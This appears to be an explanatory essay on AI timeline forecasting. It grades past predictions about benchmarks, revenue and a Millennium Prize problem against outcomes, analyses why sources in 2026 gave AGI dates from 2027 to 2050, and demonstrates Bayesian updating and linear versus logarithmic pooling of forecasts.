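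| 421 survey respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Top Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 421 survey respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Top SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 survey respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Top SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
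| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Annualised revenue of largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| DeepMind's chief executive | January 2025 | Time until DeepMind and its partners solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 12 to 18 months | Others did, after 20 to 22 months |
| Elon Musk | 2025 or earlier | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Yes | No |

### Where the forecasts fell short

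When Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel about FrontierMath in summer 2025, the best AI had solved 19% of it. Only 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030. Todd puts the top score at 94% by September 2026, more than four years before that date.

Todd is on the panel and was more bullish than most members, but reports having forecast just 32% by the end of 2026. (Murphy and colleagues list 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031 as the dates in the question, so the 32% may belong to a different year. As a forecast for 1 January 2026 it would have been a modest miss, since the score by then was about 40%.)

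Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also tended to add points when multiplying would have worked better. The top FrontierMath score rose from 19% in mid-April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year. Adding the same number of points over the next eight and a half months gives 62% in mid-September 2026, while multiplying by the same factor gives 87%, much closer to the actual 94%. Multiplying stops working soon afterwards, because no score can exceed 100%.

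Revenue also exceeded most forecasts, including those in the table from superforecasters and *AI 2027*, which many people had considered wildly aggressive. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, somewhat below the actual figure of 5.7%.

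Company leaders do well in Todd's review. When they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been about right. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by the anonymous editors of AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. By August the editors had graded five prominent predictions, and only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Musk's prediction, as well as Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the editors choose the most prominent predictions, which are probably also the rashest, and they count late successes as misses, including a six-month prediction that comes true after a year, which would be about right by Todd's standard.

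Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the forecast wait by between one and three. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI at least 21 months ahead, so the rule gives a date between the end of 2026 and mid-2030. Nobody has tested the rule on waits that long.

### The 421 forecasters

Some of the most accurate forecasts came from people who already expected fast progress. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them, mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had worked in AI, but usually for no more than five years. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction.

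The respondents' median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They were 20 points too low for Cybench and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the top score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled out.

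For each question, over a hundred people also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, which is excellent calibration, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

An outdated number explains some of the revenue error. The survey form gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the number on the form. Multiplying the correct number by 3.4 gives about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, and few people had expected growth close to that.

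Respondents did worse at predicting how OpenAI would rate the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

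### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario included dates for its predictions, so its forecasters could measure how quickly they were coming true. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a pace for each quantity, where 100% means that it changed as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third of what was predicted.

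Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026, and at about 75% in July, when they had more data. The February figure depends on the method of averaging. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they trust those figures less. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, because the graph contained an error.

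Lifland and Kokotajlo had an interest in giving themselves a good mark when they graded their own forecasts, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet and concluded that, overall, they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd still considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 28, so the transition would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. They would put these dates somewhat later because they expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow.

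More recent evidence conflicts on the pace of progress. METR found doubled progress at Anthropic, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. But Naam argues that AI's progress on real work at OpenAI is far slower than the scenario implies. Progress may be ahead of the scenario on tidy tasks and behind it on messy ones. If so, one overall percentage isn't very informative.

### The panel's time-horizon forecasts

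The LEAP panel's time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date before the survey closed. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey, and panel members gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The question concerns the longest horizon achieved by the end of 2026, so the final value can't be lower than May's. The May value already exceeds the public's forecast and is about 10% below the other two. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October thought this was on track. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that such abilities were getting harder to measure, which will make such forecasts harder to score.

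The panel's dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours (2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters) look even more cautious. Going from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight takes 1.4 doublings. The horizon would get there in late October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in late February 2027 at the older rate of seven months. It would have to double every 14 months from May 2026 to reach eight hours at the start of 2028, and every 32 months to reach it at the start of 2030. Many members presumably answered before they could see the May value, but even from 1.5 hours, doubling every seven months reaches eight hours in September 2027.

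Here superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, so Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold for every question.

### The Millennium Prize question

The panel's forecast about mathematics looks like its biggest miss, but under the question's exact terms it might still score well.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That August and September, LEAP members estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% by 2030.

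Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one problem had fallen in 25 years. That is a rate of about 4% a year, which gives

1 − 0.96^2.3 ≈ 9%

for the 2.3 years to the end of 2027, and 19% for the 5.3 years to the end of 2030. These are almost the same as the median forecasts, which therefore left very little room for AI to make such solutions more frequent. Other sceptics argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts these problems required.

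On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes how two mathematicians then accused the company of racing to scoop their work. On 20 November one of the two, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November.

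AI had therefore done what the question describes within 15 months, but the question has not resolved. Murphy and colleagues set out two conditions:

- The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, found a solution.
- For help to count as substantial, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

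The second condition should be easy to meet. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a letter that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The first condition could take much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it. The question requires only a report from the institute, which could come sooner. But The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from before AI and that the institute hasn't decided what to do about the prize. If the institute reports nothing before 2028, the question about 2027 resolves "No".

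An expert who gave 10% by 2027 would get a squared error of 0.01 if the institute does not confirm the proof in time, and 0.81 if it does. Several forecasters who gave low probabilities had cited the two-year rule and may prove right that it would delay confirmation, but those who doubted that AI could do the mathematics were wrong either way.

Most other forecasts of this kind were also much too late. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a comparable problem was about 2054, and Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* mentions forecasters who until recently didn't expect the Riemann hypothesis to be solved before 2035. In June 2026, the median forecast on a Metaculus question (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question requires the AI to work independently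 and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof guided by a mathematician probably wouldn't count.

DeepMind's chief executive came closer than any of these. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems. OpenAI's announcement came after 20 months and Alpöge's proof after 22, so he was roughly right about the date but wrong about the company.

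### How much a good record is worth

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead are little help in deciding whose date for AGI to believe. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. Epoch AI points out that people can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks capture little of what AGI requires. How much benchmarks capture is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

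The questions also overlap heavily. Many of the misses share a cause, which is that progress stayed on the faster trend of 2024. Anyone who guessed right about that would have done well on most rows of the table. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions together carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

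The record is harder to interpret because the 421 respondents chose to take part, and they were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else. If AI had stalled, the same people would have looked reckless. Reviewers also choose which forecasts to write about, and they have more reason to write after a year full of surprises.

An individual forecaster's accuracy may not last, either. Cotra came third out of the 421 for 2025. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Cotra soon decided this was too low, and by March was guessing over 100 hours. METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so it may never be clear which forecast was closer.

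No AGI forecast has resolved, but forecasters can check one of their assumptions, the rate of progress, against the record. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months now has good reason to choose an earlier date for AGI. But the record can't show how long a time horizon AGI requires.

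## Why sources gave dates from 2027 to 2050 in the same year

Three forecasts from 2026 appear to conflict. In a survey that closed in May, the LEAP panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gave Ege Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, was debating Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

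The dates differ partly because the sources were answering different questions. Most of the remaining gap comes from one disagreement about what happens once AI can do AI research.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The project revised its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026, once to later dates and three times to earlier ones. The first three rows give medians for the automated coder, which should arrive somewhat before an SAR.

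| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model with smaller early speed-ups |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from the forecasters' new assumption that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could fully automate coding. METR's study contradicted that assumption eleven months later.

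The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the December revision as a delay of about three years, from 2027 to around 2030. But Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the project's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer.

In April the main evidence was METR's faster doubling time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* also mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year only nine months after its release. The forecasters gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting automated research sooner than the forecasters did. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some people there expecting it must count slightly in its favour.

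By August the forecasters had become unhappy with time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland and colleagues added a method that uses AI companies' revenue and another that uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The wait is then

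D × log₂((target − 1) / (current − 1)) months,

where D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19 = 21 months, or May 2028.

The target matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The current value matters more, because starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by almost a year. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, in a study it thought was biased downwards.

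Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement is some evidence for that date. But he chose all the inputs himself, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's report as implying a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Under that assumption, the speed-up due to AI is 1.72 if the causes add and 2^0.8 = 1.74 if they multiply, so both formulas are consistent with the 1.7 figure.

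The uncertainty in METR's estimate affects the result far more than the choice of formula does. If the total is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. If the total is 3, the high end, AI's contribution is 2.4 or 2.6, depending on the formula.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive. Research taste, in the first row, is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

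| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming that AI research feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
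| Existing AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data about Anthropic, so they are less independent than the length of the list suggests. If something about the company misleads both its own staff and METR, it will affect several rows at once. The simple extrapolations could also give dates that are too late, because they mostly leave out any further speed-up from automation.

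The last row deserves the least weight. Under the model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs. This is a reason to doubt the model, and some reason to doubt METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the few simulations that match METR's estimate doesn't fix whatever made them so rare. The date also moves later if the simulations have to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

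### Splitting the gap into causes

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, its median is about 2057, roughly 30 years later than the AI Futures Project's date.

Part of that gap comes from different assumptions about slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, while the panel's members could allow for a slowdown. If they included a 10% chance of one that would delay AGI past 2057, removing it would move their median earlier, to when their overall probability reaches 45%, around 2053 or 2054. Kokotajlo told Patel that an SAR in 2027 is "slightly more likely than not". If that means 55%, adding the same 10% chance of a slowdown to his forecast lowers it to just under 50% and moves his median only into early 2028. The panel's median moves further because its probability rises by only 1.4 points a year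 at that stage.

The choice of milestone could explain much more of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on the panel expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of about a working year, which is eight more doublings. Those would finish in late 2034 if each took seven months, or in about 2042 if each took 18 months, which is roughly the pace the experts' own forecast implies. An SAR comes somewhat later, so a typical panel member might expect one around 2040, more than a decade before AGI.

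The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI able to automate all white-collar work to arrive within months of their SAR. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The panel's answers were also six months older. In that time, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier by more than two years. According to thezvi, Lifland told readers that his median date for an SAR had moved from about 2030 before METR's report to 2027.

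The table divides up the 30 years twice, once using the pace of progress the panel seems to expect and once using the AI Futures Project's pace. The numbers are rough, and those in the second row are little more than guesses.

| Cause | Years, at the panel's pace | Years, at the AI Futures Project's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for a slowdown | 3 | 0 |
| Requiring AGI to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised | 3 | 1 |
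| Asking about AGI instead of an SAR | 11 | 1 |
| Asking in May instead of November | 3 | 2 |
| Remaining disagreement about pace | 10 | 26 |

The wording and timing of the questions explain two-thirds of the gap at the panel's pace, but only about an eighth at the AI Futures Project's pace. Neither split is the correct one, because the distance from an SAR to AGI is part of what the two groups disagree about. The milestone and the remaining disagreement together account for 21 years in one column and 27 in the other, so most of the gap comes from beliefs about how fast AI will reach an SAR and how fast everything else will follow.

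The table has no row for who was asked, because choosing different people mostly means choosing different beliefs. The choice clearly matters, though whether the people are called experts or superforecasters may not. Superforecasters on the same panel gave 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' 2050. In August, three AI Futures Project forecasters used the same model, but their median dates for an automated coder were more than two years apart.

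The table has no row for private evidence either. The AI Futures Project's forecasters learned about Anthropic's acceleration from METR's public report. Panel members could have read it too if they had answered in November. Erdil presumably sees unpublished work at DeepMind, and he still gives 2040. A company's data can show how fast research is going now, but not how many obstacles remain.

### What Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about

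Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the *software-only singularity*, the idea that AI could keep improving AI research with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Better AI would use those resources more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and the loop would continue through many tenfold gains before running out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and he thinks Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

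When AI is used to improve AI research, progress accelerates only if each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling of research efficiency takes six months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 27 months. If each takes 20% more time, because good ideas get harder to find and there is no extra computing power for experiments, ten doublings take 13 years. Nobody has measured how doubling times change at a company where AI does all the research, because no such company exists.

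A modest difference in the estimated chance of a software-only singularity can move a forecaster's median date by a decade. Suppose two forecasters agree that such a singularity would bring full automation before 2029, and that without one, the chance of full automation is zero until 2029 and then rises by 3.4 percentage points a year.

| Chance of a software-only singularity before 2029 | Median date for full automation |
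|---|---|
| 10% | Early 2042 |
| 20% | Early 2040 |
| 30% | Mid-2037 |
| 40% | Late 2033 |
| 50% | End of 2028 |

Erdil puts the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Both think either number is high enough to need a serious plan, and Patel, who had expected a debate, found that they agreed on a lot. Their difference in probability can still put their median dates far apart. In an example with figures invented to fit Erdil's median, raising the probability from 20% to 50% brings the median forward by 11 years, even though the two forecasters agree about everything else.

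Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he gave about 2045 for AI that can do everything a remote worker does. The ratio between his expected wait and Kokotajlo's has changed less than the dates. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, Erdil recalled a 2023 discussion in which he expected to wait about three times as long as Ajeya Cotra, who expected to wait about three times as long as Kokotajlo, so his wait was about nine times Kokotajlo's. By late 2026, Erdil expected to wait about 13 years and Kokotajlo about one, though their milestones aren't identical.

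### The case for later dates

Erdil's best argument is that a measured speed-up is weak evidence for a self-sustaining one. METR found that AI was mainly helping human researchers. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Computing power was also growing throughout, so the speed-up doesn't show what would happen if AI did all the research and computing power stayed fixed.

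Erdil also expects obstacles that nobody has identified yet. In the conversation that Epoch AI published, Matthew Barnett thought only a few large gaps in AI's abilities remained, while Erdil suspected that new ones would keep appearing as old ones closed. Events so far have roughly matched Erdil's view. AI that could write fluent text turned out to be poor at long tasks, and AI that can do long software tasks is still weak at work that needs judgement.

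Hidden obstacles matter even more for the panel's milestone, because its AGI has to beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. Suppose each of ten groups of occupations has a 90% chance of meeting the standard by 2035. If the groups are independent, the chance that all ten meet it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one general improvement determines whether they all do, the chance is 90%. Forecasters who, like Kokotajlo, expect an SAR to remove the remaining weaknesses quickly are in effect assuming that the groups will meet the standard together.

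Everyday experience also gives the sceptics some support. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that it is nothing like what Patel describes. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but largely accepts the point about current models, which lack basic abilities to learn on the job. An office worker's experience is therefore good evidence about how much of the job AI can do today, but weaker evidence about AI research, where companies can use far more computing power and have unreleased models.

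### The case for 2027

Lifland and colleagues get an SAR by the end of 2027 by assuming only that the recent pace continues, without a software-only singularity. Further acceleration would bring the date forward, so a sceptic has to expect a slowdown or think that an SAR is further away than the extrapolations imply. METR looked for bottlenecks that would cause a slowdown within a year and found no significant ones, though with limited confidence.

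Todd found that most people had forecast too little progress over the previous 18 months. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates later when progress looked slow in 2025, so its forecasters don't treat every piece of news as a reason to expect AI sooner.

Such an important forecast relies on one report about one company, with most of the best evidence redacted. The report's main measurement also depends on Anthropic's own capability index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's public one, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Coding is more relevant to automating research, but an index weighted towards it will probably overstate progress in other areas.

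Ignoring the report entirely would move the date later by only one to three years, less than the objection suggests. In August, before METR published it, Kokotajlo gave an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Both dates are still far from 2050, so the redactions are a good reason to doubt 2027 in particular but not to prefer the panel's date.

A reader who accepts the report can still think the forecasters overreacted. thezvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, but would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. Lifland's own median forecasts have moved by years within a single year, and they will probably move again, not necessarily in the same direction.

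### A checklist for conflicting dates

The order matters, because the early steps are quick and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Write out both milestones in full, and check whether each concerns a capability, a product on sale or an effect on society. An SAR and the panel's AGI could be a decade apart in the mind of a single forecaster.
2. Look for an "if". The panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the 2027 forecast assumes no substantial slowdown.
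3. Check that both numbers are medians, then compare probabilities for the same year. "20% against more than 50% before 2029" describes the debate better than "2040 against 2027".
4. Find out when people answered, which may be long before publication, and what has happened since.
5. Trace each forecast to its evidence and see who supplied it. Five extrapolations from one company's data are not five separate reasons.
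6. Ask what each side expects to happen *after* the milestone. This is usually where any remaining disagreement lies.

In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that progress becomes more than three times as fast. People who disagree about when AI will reach that level can still compare their answers to this question.

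Patel's debate ended with predictions for 2027 that will partly test both views. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he expects substantial progress by then despite his 2040 median. If 2027 passes without an SAR, that will be only mild evidence against Kokotajlo, who gives an SAR by then little more than an even chance. An SAR that arrives on time but speeds up progress only modestly would be more informative. Kokotajlo would have been right about the date, and Erdil about the size of the speedup, which matters most for the dates of later milestones.

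## Combining the evidence into one estimate

To combine the five kinds of evidence, a forecaster uses the raw evidence (papers, company releases and policy documents) to revise an earlier probability, and then averages the result with aggregate judgements (surveys and market prices). The steps are:

1. Choose one milestone and one date, such as AGI by the end of 2030, and write down what would count.
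2. Choose a starting probability, called the prior, and note which evidence it already includes.
3. Update the prior on the raw evidence it leaves out.
4. Pool the result with surveys and markets, after converting them to the same milestone and date.

Repeating the steps for several dates gives a whole distribution.

### Updating the prior

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The rule is

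new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by the date, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI doesn't. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% for AGI by the end of 2030 and makes these judgements (all the numbers are invented):

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
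|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: time horizons keep doubling every four months | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Releases: a new model does most of a programmer's job | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Policy: no government has limited training runs | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

Multiplying these gives odds of 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 0.9 / 1.9 = 47%.

That is too high if the papers measured the same models that the companies released. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether AGI arrives. Otherwise, the ratio for the papers has to take the releases as given:

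P(papers, if AGI arrives and given the releases) / P(papers, if it doesn't and given the releases).

If the launches already made the test results predictable, this ratio is 1, so the 1.5 drops out and the odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.6, a probability of 37.5%. That is the extreme case. An outside test can still add information, because companies choose flattering tests for their launches. If the forecaster gives the outside test a ratio of 1.1, the probability is about 40%.

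The prior matters more than any of these ratios. Starting from 5% instead of 20%, the same two remaining ratios give only 11%. One way to choose a prior is to ignore everything about AI except how long people have been trying to build it. Tom Davidson developed a model of this kind, which Epoch AI summarises in a review of timeline forecasts. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next m is

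m / (n + m + 1).

Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, and about 70 years have passed without AGI. If each year counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 4/75 chance (about 5%) of AGI by the end of 2030 and a 24/95 chance (about 25%) by the end of 2050. The rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which Davidson thought unreasonable. His version also allows for growth in computing power and research effort, and gives 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050.

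A forecaster can also use somebody else's forecast as the prior, but then has to check its date. If the prior comes from a December 2024 survey, only evidence from after that month counts as new, and the forecaster can't include the survey again in the pooling step.

### One release in five places

One event can appear in all five kinds of evidence, as the release of Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic released the model in February 2026 with a system card. METR tested it and published a time horizon of 12 hours, which became part of the research evidence. That result was public before LEAP's panel answered its questions about AGI in April and May, and people on Metaculus and Kalshi could revise their forecasts the day it appeared. In a review for policymakers, Sarma and colleagues cite the system card for the claim that AI tools substantially boost research productivity. At least some of the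 panelists and traders probably took the model into account, but nobody knows how much it changed their forecasts.

Suppose the correct likelihood ratio for the release is 2, which takes a forecaster from 20% to 33%. Someone who sees it reported in five places and applies the 2 each time multiplies the odds by 32 and ends up at 89%. A more careful forecaster who treats the four later appearances as weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.3 each, still ends up at 59%.

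The remedy is to list events rather than documents. Each event gets one ratio, and each further document about it gets a ratio only for what it adds. A second report adds something when the first might have been wrong. If the forecaster had cut the ratio for the launch from 2 to 1.6 because the company might have been exaggerating, and METR then confirmed the company's results, it would be fair to restore the ratio to 2, but not to multiply 1.6 by 2.

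### Pooling with markets and surveys

Now suppose that a market puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and a survey puts it at 15%, and that both use the forecaster's definition. The market price is a conclusion and has no likelihood ratio, so the forecaster should not multiply it in as another piece of evidence. Multiplying the forecaster's odds by the market's odds gives 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26, or a probability of about 20%, which makes no sense as a compromise because it is lower than both the forecaster's estimate and the market's.

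A subtler version of the mistake is to work out how far the traders moved and update the forecaster's estimate by the same ratio. If the traders also started at 20% (odds of 0.25), reaching 30% (odds of 0.43) took a ratio of 0.43 / 0.25 = 1.7. Multiplying the forecaster's odds by that ratio gives 1.03, or 51%, which is higher than both the forecaster's 37.5% and the market's 30%. This would be correct only if the traders had relied entirely on evidence that the forecaster hadn't seen. In practice they read about the same launches and METR results, so the forecaster's 37.5% already includes most of that update.

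Averaging avoids both errors, and there are two common ways to do it. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the probabilities:

(37.5% + 30% + 15%) / 3 = 27.5%.

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

(0.6 × 0.43 × 0.18)^(1/3) = 0.36, or 26%.

Unequal weights are easy to include. Linear pooling multiplies each probability by its weight, and logarithmic pooling raises each set of odds to the power of its weight.

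| Weight on own estimate, market and survey | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.5% | 26% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 31% | 30% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 24% | 23% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 34.5% | 34% |

The weight given to each kind of evidence matters much more than the method used to combine them. Past accuracy is the obvious basis for the weights, although the record so far covers only short-term questions.

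The pooling method matters when one source is very confident. If the survey's estimate were 1% instead of 15%, linear pooling would give 23% and logarithmic pooling 12%. If it were 0.1%, linear pooling would hardly change, at 22.5%, while logarithmic pooling would fall to 6%. Whether logarithmic pooling's greater sensitivity improves the estimate depends on whether the confident source has good evidence or is overconfident.

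Logarithmic pooling also has a theoretical advantage. If a new result doubles everyone's odds, the forecaster gets 42% whether they update the three estimates and then pool them, or pool first and then update. With linear pooling, the order slightly changes the answer.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear method. In one of its examples, two experts give probabilities of 10% and 1%, and a listener has no idea which to trust. The linear average is 5.5% and the logarithmic average is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, then the correct probability is 5.5% (half of 10% plus half of 1%). This is a good argument for linearly pooling models with incompatible assumptions. It is weaker for people who each hold a different part of the evidence, because then neither is simply right or wrong.

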